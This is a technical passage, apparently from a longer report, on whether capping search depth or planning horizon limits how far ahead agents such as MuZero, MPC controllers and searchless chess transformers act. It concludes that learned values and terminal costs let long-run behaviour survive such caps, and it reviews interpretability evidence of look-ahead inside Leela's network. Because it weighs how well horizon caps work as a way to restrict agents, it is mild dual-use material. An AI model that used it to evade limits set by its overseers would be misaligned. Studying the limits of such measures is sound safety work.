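The first term of the loss pulls the value towards the game's actual result. The second is smallest when the network's priors equal the search's visit shares, so training makes the moves the network suggests before searching resemble the outcome of a search. A third term discourages large weights.

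If the search in the example gives 70 of its first 100 visits to move B, the target for B is 0.7, up from a prior of 0.3. After training, the network gives B a higher probability without any search. The next search from a similar position starts with that higher prior and can spend more simulations on what happens after B. Its results then become new targets.

*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that this improves the policy only if the values the search uses are accurate enough. It also identifies a bottleneck in learning those values, which can improve more slowly than the priors because a 200-move game provides 200 sets of visit shares but only one result.

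Search depth does not limit how far ahead learned values reach. When the value function is trained on final results, a position from move 10 of a 200-move game is labeled with the result 190 moves later, however shallow the search was. If the training target comes from a search instead, the values can still reach further ahead with each round of training.

Suppose all values in the workshop example start at zero, and in each round the agent runs a two-step search from every state and stores the best score as that state's new value. After two rounds the stored values cover four steps, so in the third round the agent chooses to build, even though no search has simulated more than two steps. If the agent also trains a policy on that round's choices, the policy will build without any search.

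AlphaZero repeats the cycle on a large scale. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports using 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, for a total of almost 2.9 billion samples, possibly with repeats. Searching for a single move in a later game takes far less computation than training did.

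### MuZero's five-step model

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. Its successor MuZero uses a learned model in place of the rules. One part of its network turns past observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers that need not resemble the board or screen. A second part takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third part predicts priors and a value from each hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a position.

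Schrittwieser and colleagues trained this model by picking a moment from a recorded game, running the model forward through the next five actions the agent took, and comparing its predictions at each step with the rewards, visit shares and value targets from the recording. In board games, the value target is the final result. In Atari games, it is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards plus the discounted value that the search found ten steps later.

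Training MuZero's model over five steps limits neither its search depth nor its behavioural horizon. MuZero can apply the model as many times as a branch requires, and it ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues also gave it up to ten seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training. It still matched the performance of AlphaZero's search, which used the exact rules.

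MuZero used a discount factor of 0.997 in Atari, the same as DreamerV3. This gave it an effective horizon of 333 steps, more than 60 times the length of the imagined training sequences.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record for average score across 57 Atari games. To see how much search contributed to learning, Schrittwieser and colleagues retrained the network on Ms. Pacman using Q-learning without search. The network improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They suggest that search gives a stronger training signal than Q-learning's targets.

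Another version, MuZero Reanalyze, searches recorded positions again with the latest network and uses the new visit shares as the policy target in 80 per cent of training updates. With 200 million frames of play per game on Atari, it reached a median score of 731 per cent of the human level, while the best earlier method in the comparison reached 431 per cent. The agent's network can therefore learn from new search results while the agent takes no new actions, and a log of its behaviour would not record this learning.

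### Capping the search during training

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied which of MuZero's uses of search matter across eight tasks. Ms. Pacman and Hero are Atari games, and Minipacman is a small maze game with changing mazes. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and 9x9 Go is Go on a small board. The other three tasks are physics simulations in which an agent must swing up a double pendulum (Acrobot), run (Cheetah) or stand up (Humanoid).

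MuZero can use search to compute training targets, and to choose actions both while gathering training data and after training. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses off in different combinations and scored each combination on a scale from 0 for an untrained network to 100 for full MuZero.

| Variant | Search for training targets | Search for actions in training | Search for actions in tests | Median score |
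|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step | None | None | 46.7 |
| Data | One step | Unlimited depth | None | 66.7 |
| Learn | Unlimited depth | None | None | 68.5 |
| Learn+Data | Unlimited depth | Unlimited depth | None | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Unlimited depth | Unlimited depth | Unlimited depth | 100 |

Most of the improvement over the One-Step variant comes from search during training. Better targets and better data each raise the median by about 20 points, and together they raise it by 43.6 points. Searching at test time adds less than 10 points. Even the One-Step variant, which never looks more than one step ahead or searches at test time, reaches almost half of MuZero's median performance.

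In a separate experiment, Hamrick and colleagues capped search depth directly. They trained agents with a maximum depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or with no maximum, and kept the number of simulations the same. When a simulation reached the maximum depth, it stopped and backed up the value estimate. In the tests, the agents chose actions from the policy network alone, so their scores measure what the network had learned from the capped searches.

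Search depth made little difference in most tasks. Two-step searches were enough for reasonable play even in 9x9 Go and Sokoban, the two games where Hamrick and colleagues had expected deeper search to be most useful. In Sokoban, a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before the player runs out of options.

The likely reason is that the cap applied only to the search. The value estimate at the end of each branch still used a discount factor of 0.995 in the Atari and physics tasks and 0.99 in Sokoban, which give effective horizons of 200 and 100 steps. In Go, it estimated the result of the whole game without discounting. Through training, the policy also comes to account for these long-term outcomes.

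Depth still mattered in several tasks. Hamrick and colleagues measured how consistently reward rose with depth, but not by how much, using a rank correlation that is 1 if reward always rises. It was 0.96 in Go, 0.59 in Sokoban, 0.55 in Acrobot and 0.52 in Ms. Pacman. In Minipacman it was −0.88, so deeper search made the agent worse. They found no clear effect in Cheetah, Humanoid or Hero.

They also tested a simpler version of the search that used the pUCT formula only for the first move and drew all later moves at random from the policy network's probabilities. Outside Go, this made no detectable difference. Much of what the network learned in training could therefore come from simply comparing first moves, with the existing policy and value estimates supplying the rest.

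These results may partly reflect easy benchmarks. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular tasks don't fully test sophisticated reasoning, and the tasks they used were mostly deterministic and fully observable. Go, where search depth mattered most, may be a better guide to problems in which an opponent can refute a plausible plan several moves later.

### How few simulations are enough

The number of simulations in training had a stronger and more general effect than search depth. More simulations improved the trained policy in all eight tasks, although too many made it worse in several. In Go, the agent learned nothing with very few simulations. In Ms. Pacman, two simulations per move were enough for it to learn well.

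Budgets this small require a different training target. With only two simulations, a move's share of the visits can only be 0, a half or 1, which says little about how good it is. For these experiments, Hamrick and colleagues used the values from the search instead:

new target for action a ∝ P(a) × exp(Q(a)/0.1)

The symbol ∝ means that the algorithm rescales the results to add up to 1. If two actions have equal priors and one has a Q 0.1 higher, its target probability is e (about 2.7) times as large. A small difference in value can therefore change the policy noticeably after only a few simulations. The formula sets Q to zero for actions that the search never tried. This biases the target against them, but it worked better in practice than using the network's own value estimate.

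Schrittwieser and colleagues got a similar result with the ordinary visit-based target. MuZero learned an effective policy for Ms. Pacman even when it trained with six simulations per move, fewer than the eight available actions. Networks that trained with more simulations improved faster when all were tested with 50 simulations per move.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), about training a chess program on limited hardware, warns that small searches may mostly repeat the network's initial preferences, and so produce many positions but few corrections for the network to learn from. A search adds something to the policy only when its result differs from the policy's first suggestion, and in chess a few simulations may not be enough to find a strong reply to a tempting move.

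Limiting the training budget can slow the transfer of search results into the network, and in Go it stopped the transfer altogether. But very small budgets still work in simpler tasks, so a low limit alone gives little assurance that the transfer will be slowed.

### Removing the search after training

The strictest depth cap at deployment is no search, so the policy network chooses every action. Comparing full MuZero with the Learn+Data variant tests this cap, because both use unlimited search in training but only full MuZero searches when tested.

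| Task | With search in tests | Without search in tests | Share of improvement over untrained network kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero, points | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100% |
| Minipacman, points | 310 | 300 | 97% |
| Cheetah, reward | 886 | 840 | 95% |
| Ms. Pacman, points | 45,347 | 41,960 | 93% |
| Sokoban, puzzles solved | 97% | 85% | 88% |
| Humanoid, reward | 788 | 692 | 88% |
| 9x9 Go, games won | 72% | 40% | 56% |
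| Acrobot, reward | 620 | 203 | 33% |

In six of the eight tasks, the agent keeps at least 88 per cent of what it gained from training. In Sokoban, the network still solves 85 per cent of the puzzles without simulating any pushes. This result is especially relevant to horizon caps, since a policy that ignored the later consequences of a push would often get stuck.

In Hamrick and colleagues' experiments with MuZero, search at test time was crucial only in Acrobot and Go. In Go, against the program Pachi set to strong amateur strength, removing the search cut MuZero's win rate from 72 to 40 per cent. The untrained network won no games. A cap on the planning horizon would weaken an agent of this kind considerably, but not to the level of one that considers only the next move.

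Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that longer searches helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari, and the benefit in Go persisted throughout training. In Atari, MuZero performed well even with a single simulation per move, which means it chose actions solely from its policy network. They suggest that the policy had internalised the benefits of search by the end of training. Increasing the number of simulations to about 100 per move improved its Atari scores slightly, and further increases did not help.

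A network that scores highly without search may be planning internally, or it may be recognising types of position and producing actions that worked in them before. In either case, a cap on search depth leaves the learned behaviour in place.

Hamrick and colleagues also tested adding search to networks that had finished training. With 625 simulations per move instead of the usual 10 to 50, the median score across seven tasks fell by 4.7 points relative to the baseline. Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator turned this into a gain of only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman was an exception, where the score more than doubled, but the simulator also contained information the agent could not normally observe, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

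When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, performance collapsed, even with an exact simulator. Breadth-first search ignores the policy network, tries every action at one depth before going deeper, and relies mainly on the values. In Sokoban, a search just large enough to try each of the five possible actions once did much worse than the policy alone. The values were unreliable for actions that the policy rarely took. Hallak and colleagues found the same weakness with one-step search in Breakout.

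Hamrick and colleagues tested whether search helps in unfamiliar situations by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and testing them on new ones. With the learned model, search raised scores slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores dropped sharply beyond that. Searching with an exact simulator helped more, mainly for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what training directly on the new mazes would have achieved. The researchers conclude that search in difficult environments is ineffective without a good value function or policy to guide it.

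These experiments suggest that limiting an agent by capping its search depth at deployment removes only what deeper search would have added at that moment, which is a lot in Go and little in most of the other tasks. The network keeps what it learned from earlier searches. Capping the depth in training as well does not solve this problem, because even two-step searches can teach a network to act for the long run if they end in estimates of long-term value.

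## Replanning at every step in model-predictive control

Chemical plants and oil refineries have used model-predictive control since the 1980s, and engineers now also use it for power systems, vehicles and robots. An MPC controller repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Use a model to find the sequence of H actions with the lowest predicted cost.
3. Carry out the first action and discard the rest.
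4. Go back to step 1.

Control engineers minimise costs where reinforcement learning maximises rewards, but a cost is just a reward with its sign reversed. The total that the controller minimises in step 2 is:

ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … (H terms) + F(state after H steps)

Here x is the state, u is the action, ℓ is the running cost of each step and F is the terminal cost. Many controllers leave F out. The plan may also have to satisfy hard constraints, such as a maximum torque or a minimum distance from an obstacle.

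Replanning corrects for surprises, because a robot that someone has pushed off course makes its next plan from its new position. It also moves the planning window forward, so events just beyond the end of one plan fall within the next. But replanning alone gives the controller no information about what lies beyond the current window. That information has to come from the running cost or the terminal cost.

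### The robot and the wall

Suppose a robot is 100 squares from home on an open floor. It can move one square per step, and its running cost is its distance from home after the move. It plans with a horizon of H = 1 and no terminal cost. Moving towards home costs 99 and standing still costs 100, so the robot moves. It makes the same kind of choice 100 times and gets home by the shortest route, although none of its plans was longer than one step.

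The robot succeeds because its running cost already contains the long-range information. From d squares away, the lowest-cost trip home has a total cost of (d − 1) + (d − 2) + … + 0 = d(d − 1)/2. This total rises with d, so the square nearest to home also has the lowest remaining cost, and the designer's distance measure can serve as a value function. If the robot instead incurred a flat cost of 1 for every step until it arrived, a one-step planner 100 squares away would rate all moves equally.

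Now suppose the robot is 20 squares from home inside a U-shaped wall, against the closed end, with home on the other side. The distance measure ignores walls. To get out, the robot must first make seven moves that take it further from home, four back out of the U and three sideways to get past one of its arms. It can then reach home in 27 moves.

After 14 moves of this detour, the robot is again 20 squares from home, and its total penalty is 49 higher than if it had stood still. The next moves reduce that difference by 1, 2, 3 and so on. These reductions add up to 45 after nine moves and 55 after ten, so the detour beats standing still only in plans of at least 24 steps. With H = 23, the robot stands behind the wall forever. Replanning doesn't help, because the robot starts from the same square each time and computes the same plan.

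An exact terminal cost solves the problem at H = 1. The robot leaves immediately because the total cost of the trip is 519 if it leaves now and 539 if it waits one step first.

Lookahead depth alone is therefore a poor predictor of what the robot will do. A one-step planner crosses a large room, while a 23-step planner cannot get around a small wall. Anyone who relies on capping H also has to examine the running cost, because a cost that measures progress towards a distant goal can lead a very short-sighted planner to that goal.

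### Why a moderate horizon is often enough

Replanning can also keep an activity going for much longer than any single plan. Suppose a machine earns 3 per step while it works, but breaks permanently unless the controller spends 1 on upkeep at every step. With H = 1, the controller skips the upkeep because the benefit comes a step later. With H = 2, the best plan includes upkeep in the first step and skips it in the second. The controller carries out only the first step before replanning in the same way, so it maintains the machine forever, even though every plan skips upkeep in the second step.

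Holtman argues that an agent with an N-step horizon will not make investments that take more than N steps to yield a net gain. This still holds when the agent replans at every step, but the agent can sustain a project indefinitely if each stage yields a net gain within N steps.

The best plan for a long period tends to move towards a favourable steady state, stay close to it for most of the time and leave it only near the end, when there is no longer any reason to preserve it. This is called the turnpike property, after a type of toll road, because on a long journey it is worth going out of your way to reach the fast road and staying on it until you are near your destination. According to the survey *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025), some of the theorems date from work in econometrics in the 1960s.

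An MPC controller never carries out the last part of such a plan. If the window is long enough for the plan to settle near the steady state, the first action is almost the same as in an infinitely long plan.

A heating system shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a room is x degrees from its target temperature, and the controller can change the temperature by u degrees per step. The running cost is x² + u², which penalizes the temperature gap before each action and the effort of the action. There is no terminal cost.

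| Lookahead depth H | Share of the gap closed at each step | Long-run cost compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | Grows without limit |
| 2 | 50% | 3.0% higher |
| 3 | 60% | 0.06% higher |
| 4 | 61.5% | 0.001% higher |
| Unlimited | 61.8% | Optimal |

At H = 1 the controller does nothing, because heating takes effort now and reduces the gap only in the next step. But at H = 3 it already behaves almost exactly like a controller with no cap.

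Lars Grüne and other control theorists have proved general results of this kind for economic MPC, which allows the running cost to measure something like energy use or production instead of distance from a chosen target. *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (2022) summarises them. If the best long-run behaviour is a steady state, a controller with no terminal cost comes close to the best possible average performance, and the shortfall approaches zero as the horizon grows.

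The proof in *Robust Economic Model Predictive Control without Terminal Conditions* (2019) uses the turnpike property to compare several plans, each of which spends all but a small part of the horizon near the steady state. If the horizon is long enough, there must be a stretch of time when all the plans are near it at once. The proof then compares their costs up to that stretch, and the error from ignoring everything later shrinks as the horizon gets longer. Rosenfelder, Köhler and Allgöwer (2019), in *Stability and performance in transient average constrained economic MPC without terminal constraints*, use the same property to bound the performance of controllers that must also keep certain averages within limits.

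These results require, roughly, that time spent away from the best steady state incurs extra running cost, and that the controller can recover only a limited amount of that extra cost by moving between states. They also require that the system can reach the steady state at a reasonable cost.

The theorems describe what happens as the horizon grows, and they do not guarantee that any particular horizon is long enough for a delayed payoff. The horizon must give the plan time to reach the better state and make up for the losses along the way. The robot behind the wall needs a horizon of 24 steps, and the workshop planner described earlier needs six. With a shorter horizon, the plan settles at a worse steady state, such as standing behind the wall, and replanning keeps the system there. The same cap can therefore have almost no effect on a heating system but completely prevent an investment.

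Even a planner with a long window can fail if the best behaviour is a cycle. Suppose a delivery van earns 1 for each step it waits at the depot, 0 for driving out and 3 for coming back. Driving out and back repeatedly earns an average of 1.5 per step. With H = 2, the van leaves at once. With H = 3, it can make one trip and wait for one step, which earns 4 whether the wait comes before or after the trip. If the planner settles ties by waiting, the van waits, faces the same tie at the next step and never leaves. The same happens at every odd H.

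*Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* handles cyclic behaviour by linearly reducing the weight of later steps. In the van's three-step plan, weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 make leaving immediately worth 2.33 and waiting first worth 2, so the van leaves. Here discounting makes the agent more willing to act for a later payment because it removes the appeal of delaying the trip.

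### Terminal costs and stability

A short window can also be dangerous. A car with a 10-step window may drive at full speed towards a barrier that is 12 steps away. If it needs 11 steps to brake, no safe plan is left by the time the barrier falls within the window. Control engineers want recursive feasibility, meaning that if a controller has a plan that satisfies the constraints now, it will also have one at the next step. They also want stability, meaning that the system settles at its target.

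In 2000, David Mayne, James Rawlings and two colleagues published a survey, *Constrained model predictive control: Stability and optimality*, that set out conditions guaranteeing both. Each plan must end in a terminal set, a region in which some simple backup controller could keep the system forever without breaking a constraint. Under the backup controller, the terminal cost must also fall at every step by at least the running cost of that step:

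F(x′) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, u)

Here x′ is the state after the backup controller's action u.

Suppose the controller has just carried out the first action of a plan and the model is exact. It can form a new plan by keeping the remaining actions and adding one action from the backup controller at the end. The new plan obeys the constraints because the old plan did and the backup controller keeps the system inside the terminal set. Its total cost no longer includes the running cost of the action just taken. The inequality ensures that the running cost of the added action plus the new terminal cost is no more than the old terminal cost.

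The best new plan has a cost no higher than this one's, so the planned cost falls at every step by at least the running cost of the step just taken. If costs are never negative, the planned cost cannot fall below zero, so the running costs must shrink to zero. If only the target has zero cost, the system settles there.

In the heating example, a backup controller could close the whole gap in one step at a running cost of 2x², so a terminal cost of F(x) = 2x² satisfies the inequality. With this terminal cost, a one-step planner that would otherwise do nothing closes two-thirds of the gap at every step, and its long-run cost is only 0.4 per cent above the optimum.

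The true remaining cost is about 1.618x², so this terminal cost is 24 per cent too high, but it still works very well. As in the workshop, an exact terminal value makes the planner optimal at any H. An exact F gives the lowest possible cost of everything after the first H steps, so the plan that minimises the cost of the first H steps plus F also minimises the total cost over an infinite horizon.

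Terminal costs can also help where the turnpike results for short windows do not apply. *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs* (2024) proves that suitable terminal costs stabilise controllers for a broader class of problems, under a weaker condition on how much cost a controller can recover by moving between states.

A suitable F is hard to find. *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* notes that designing terminal conditions takes considerable work before deployment, including identifying the best long-run behaviour. Robotics researchers have tried to obtain terminal costs automatically, from planning algorithms or neural networks.

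### A map as a terminal cost

Hatch and Boots (2021), in *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control*, obtain a terminal cost without machine learning. A standard route planner searches backwards from the goal and builds a tree of points, each labelled with the cost of getting from there to the goal. Hatch and Boots use the whole tree as an approximate value function, whereas robots usually keep only the best path.

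The controller samples many short action sequences and simulates each one. At the end of each simulated path, it looks for nearby points in the tree, adds the cost of reaching each point to that point's remaining cost, and takes the lowest total. If no point is close enough, it gives the path an infinite cost.

Hatch and Boots tested this on simulated robots in four layouts, with 50 randomly built trees for each. They compared a controller that used the full tree with one that used only the points on the best path. With fixed obstacles, the two controllers did about equally well. When they added moving obstacles that the tree did not account for, the single-path controller failed much more often, while the full-tree controller failed only slightly more often.

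Both controllers had long-range information, but a robot with only the single path could dodge an obstacle and end up too far from the path to know how to reach the goal. With the full tree, it could continue along another branch without building a new plan. Each control step took about 15 milliseconds with the full tree and 7 with the single path. So we can't infer much from a cap on H about how far-sighted a robot is if it also has a map with a cost at every point, even if the robot has never been trained.

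### Learned terminal costs on a robot arm

The clearest test of a learned terminal cost on a physical robot comes from Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*. They trained neural networks by value iteration, using short optimised plans to produce the training targets. They did not discount later costs, so the networks estimate the entire future cost.

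In one simulation, a point had to move around an obstacle to reach a target. The controller got it around the obstacle when using the network's estimate as its terminal cost, but without the network it got stuck in a corner, like the robot behind the U-shaped wall.

Another simulation involved a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the controller had to swing it back and forth several times. With the learned terminal cost, the total cost of the movement depended only slightly on lookahead depth:

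| Lookahead depth, in steps | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.57 |
| 10 | 4.50 |
| 20 | 4.41 |

The cost was only 3.6 per cent higher with one step of lookahead than with 20. Longer plans still helped because the model's exact predictions replaced more of the network's approximate ones. Jordana and colleagues also found, in 1,000 simulated runs of a robot arm, that longer lookahead brought the cost closer to that of a near-infinite-horizon controller. Longer lookahead had the same effect with a network trained directly on almost exact values, so they attribute the remaining error to the network's limits.

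They then tested a real KUKA industrial arm, which had to move back and forth between two targets with a thin rod between them. The planner looked half a second ahead, in ten steps of 50 milliseconds. With no terminal cost, the arm tried to pass under the rod and got stuck. With the learned terminal cost, it went over the rod and reached the target. The two controllers had the same lookahead depth and starting guess for each plan, and differed only in the terminal cost.

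The arm that went over the rod had higher costs than the other arm at first, because the detour required faster movements and more torque. Its total cost became lower only after it reached the target. It accepted an immediate loss for a later gain, which a half-second cap might seem to rule out.

The terminal cost provided long-range guidance that depended on training, so it became less useful in unfamiliar situations. When the researchers turned the rod to angles outside the training range, the arm could no longer reliably find a way around it. The planner still satisfied its short-range collision constraints, which did not depend on training because it checked them with its model at each simulated step.

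### Larger learned controllers

*Plan Online, Learn Offline*, in which a simulated humanoid learned to stand up with the help of a value function, also trains its values on the results of short optimised plans. It assumes that the planner has a perfect model, whereas TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 learn the model too. Like MuZero, they plan with predicted hidden states, rewards and values, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they never reconstruct the original observation.

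Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, tested the method on 104 simulated control tasks with the same settings throughout, and found that it clearly outperformed the earlier methods they compared it with. They also trained a single agent with 317 million parameters to perform 80 tasks with different bodies and sets of actions. Performance improved with the size of the network and the amount of data, so a developer can improve such an agent without changing how many steps it plans ahead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still lists robustness, reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems for this family of methods.

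*Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (Alavilli, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an off-road driving system that combines a planner that looks 40 metres ahead with a trained policy that steers the vehicle. The planner samples 100 routes and scores a point every four metres along each one. Each score combines the straight-line distance to the goal with a learned estimate of how well the policy would cope with the terrain at that point.

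The system was tested in a driving simulator on 64 trips of 70 to 170 metres, each with a limit of 50 seconds. The baseline planner used the distance to the goal and a penalty for steep slopes. A third version of the system kept updating its value estimates as it drove.

| Outcome | Baseline | Learned values | Learned values with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 35 | 55 | 52 |
| Got stuck | 28 | 7 | 6 |
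| Ran out of time | 1 | 2 | 6 |

(The paper's text gives 54 successes for the version with updates, but 52 is consistent with the failures it lists.)

The baseline tended to stay close to the straight line to the goal and got stuck on difficult ground, while the vehicle with learned values took longer routes over smoother terrain. The learned values mainly give the planner a better running cost. The result does not show that they extended its view beyond 40 metres, because Alavilli and colleagues trained the value estimates on episodes that ended at the next waypoint, so each estimate covers only a short stretch of driving. Between 40 metres and the goal, the planner relies on straight-line distance, as the robot on the open floor does.

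The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the values, because the baseline differed in other ways, including how it penalized slopes. The version with updates retrained its value estimates every two seconds during a trip, so a test before departure would not have measured the estimates the vehicle later used.

### When looking further ahead makes things worse

The error bounds for learned models imply that a longer plan can do worse than a shorter one. Hong, Pajarinen and Peters (2019) tested this in *Model-based Lookahead Reinforcement Learning* on simulated movement tasks, using a learned model to plan 2, 5 or 20 steps ahead, with and without a learned value at the end of the plan.

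The value estimate improved performance at all three depths. But with the value estimate, planning 20 steps ahead did about as well as planning five. Hong and colleagues contrast this with the results of *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, which used a perfect model, and suggest that accumulating model errors cancelled the benefit of the longer plan. In such a system, a cap of five steps would hardly reduce performance.

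A more thorough search can have a similar drawback. In the two hardest tasks, a method that repeatedly refined its action sequences did worse than one that sampled them at random. The refined plans had the highest predicted returns but surprisingly low real ones, probably because the search had found sequences whose returns the model overestimated. Hong and colleagues got better results by averaging the actions of several high-scoring plans than by taking the highest-scoring one.

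Uncertain forecasts cause the same problem even when the model of the vehicle itself is good. In *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control*, Bøhn, Gros and colleagues (2021) simulated a vehicle that had to follow a path and avoid obstacles. The further away an obstacle was, the less accurate the vehicle's information about its position. Each step lasted a tenth of a second.

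Of the fixed horizons tested, ten steps gave the best overall score, which included a small penalty for computation. With five steps, the vehicle sometimes got stuck in front of large obstacles, and adding a learned terminal cost partly solved this. With longer horizons, the vehicle could take a longer way around one obstacle when that might shorten the whole trip, but its routes were more sensitive to errors in the predicted positions. The learned terminal cost also helped less at long horizons, partly because it too lacked accurate information about distant obstacles.

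Bøhn and colleagues then trained a separate policy to choose a horizon of 1 to 50 steps before each plan. It learned to vary the horizon with the situation, and it scored about 8 per cent better on the obstacle task than the best fixed horizon. The only cap on this controller's lookahead is the 50-step maximum, five times the best fixed horizon, so its typical planning depth should not be treated as a limit.

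## Long-term play and planning stored in network weights

MuZero's policy network still performed well in most tasks after Hamrick and colleagues switched off the search. Training could lead a network to act for the long run without searching in either of two different ways. It may give the network habits, which link types of situation to actions that eventually paid off, or it may produce an internal computation that represents future steps each time the network chooses an action.

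Suppose the workshop agent observes what a finished factory would pay per step, and this payment was always 5 in training. If it drops to 1, building is worth only 6.6 and selling is worth 10. A network that has a habit of building whenever the workshop is idle will still build, while one that works out the later payments will switch to selling. But a habit could also produce this switch if the payment had varied in training. The network could have learned to build when the payment is above about 1.5 and sell when it is below, without representing any of the steps in between.

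Researchers often cannot distinguish learned habits from internal planning by behaviour alone, so they have to examine what happens inside the network. The difference matters for safety because habits tend to fail in situations unlike the training data, while internal planning might produce a new long-term plan.

### Chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known demonstration of how much planning a network can store in its weights. The team took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, an engine that searches, to rate every legal move in 530 million positions. This produced about 15 billion ratings, which would take 8,864 days to compute one at a time, at about a twentieth of a second each. The researchers then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind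 most language models, to predict the ratings.

The largest of these networks has 270 million parameters. It rates the legal moves in the current position and never simulates a reply. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against human players on Lichess and solved puzzles with difficulty ratings of up to 2867.

"Amortized" in the title means that the computation for planning is done mainly in training. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes the method as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. Stockfish's ratings reflect what its searches found many moves ahead, and the network approximates those ratings in a single pass. Distant consequences therefore influence the network's moves even though its lookahead depth is zero.

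Monroe and Chalmers trained a searchless network, CF-240M, for playing strength rather than to copy an engine. One of their test positions is a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break however long it tries. A search of fixed depth cannot prove that such a position is a draw, because there are always more moves to try beyond that depth. CF-240M finds the only drawing move and evaluates the position as drawn. By recognising a pattern, a network can therefore judge a long-run outcome that simulating a fixed number of moves can't settle.

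Other searchless networks have followed. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trains one on evaluations from the newer Stockfish 17 and tests it on unfamiliar kinds of position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. BT4 also plays at grandmaster level without search, and it won all five games against a human rated above 2100.

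The strongest chess engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026. These ratings come from matches between computers, so comparing them with the 2895 rating on Lichess does not measure how much search adds. It is also impossible to tell from a rating whether a searchless network relies on habits or on internal lookahead.

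### Future moves inside Leela's network

Leela uses AlphaZero's training method, and its policy network can play on its own. The version that most researchers have studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads move information between squares. Researchers can therefore examine what the network has stored at a given square in a given layer.

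Researchers use two main techniques to look for planning inside a network. Probing trains a small classifier to read a fact, such as a future move, from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Activation patching can show that the network does use some information, by replacing the activations at one place in the network with those from a run on a different input and measuring how much the output changes.

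Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that each have a single winning move. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller version of Leela could solve, since simple patterns might be enough to solve those. They also discarded the puzzles that the full network got wrong. This left about 22,500.

In one of these, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

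To test this, Jenner and colleagues changed each board slightly, such as by removing a piece. They selected changes that greatly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the smaller network's, so that simple pattern matching would mostly miss the difference. Then they copied activations from Leela's run on the changed board into its run on the original board, one square and layer at a time.

Patching the square where the third move lands in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed squares and the first move's landing square, had a smaller average effect, equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 per cent.

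The important location also shifts across the layers. It is the square with the changed piece in the early layers, the third move's square in the middle layers, and the first move's square in the last layers. This fits a computation that works out a future move and then uses it to choose the present one.

A single attention head in layer 12 seems to do much of the transfer. Jenner and colleagues set to zero the one number that controls how much information it moves from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop in the correct move's probability from 50 to 18 per cent. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 such numbers together had a much smaller effect. In positions where Leela finds a single best line, a probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

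These results show that a network can learn to look ahead without being programmed to. They do not show that Leela looks ahead in every position, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does. Their selection of puzzles also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original set. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles.

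*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, using 2,200 seven-move puzzles for the longest lines. Probe accuracy fell for more distant moves. For the seventh move it was low, but still higher than for a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The layer-12 head also mattered for the fifth and seventh moves, which suggests that the network reuses a mechanism for different distances.

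Cruz also examined 609 puzzles for signs that the network considers more than one line of play. Corrupting the squares involved in one line often led the network to choose the alternative, as one would expect if it compares possible futures.

Leela doesn't seem to apply one general search procedure to every position, because the mechanism varies with the type of position. The layer-12 head is important when the opponent captures on the square the first move went to and the player's next move goes elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, patching any single head has little effect.

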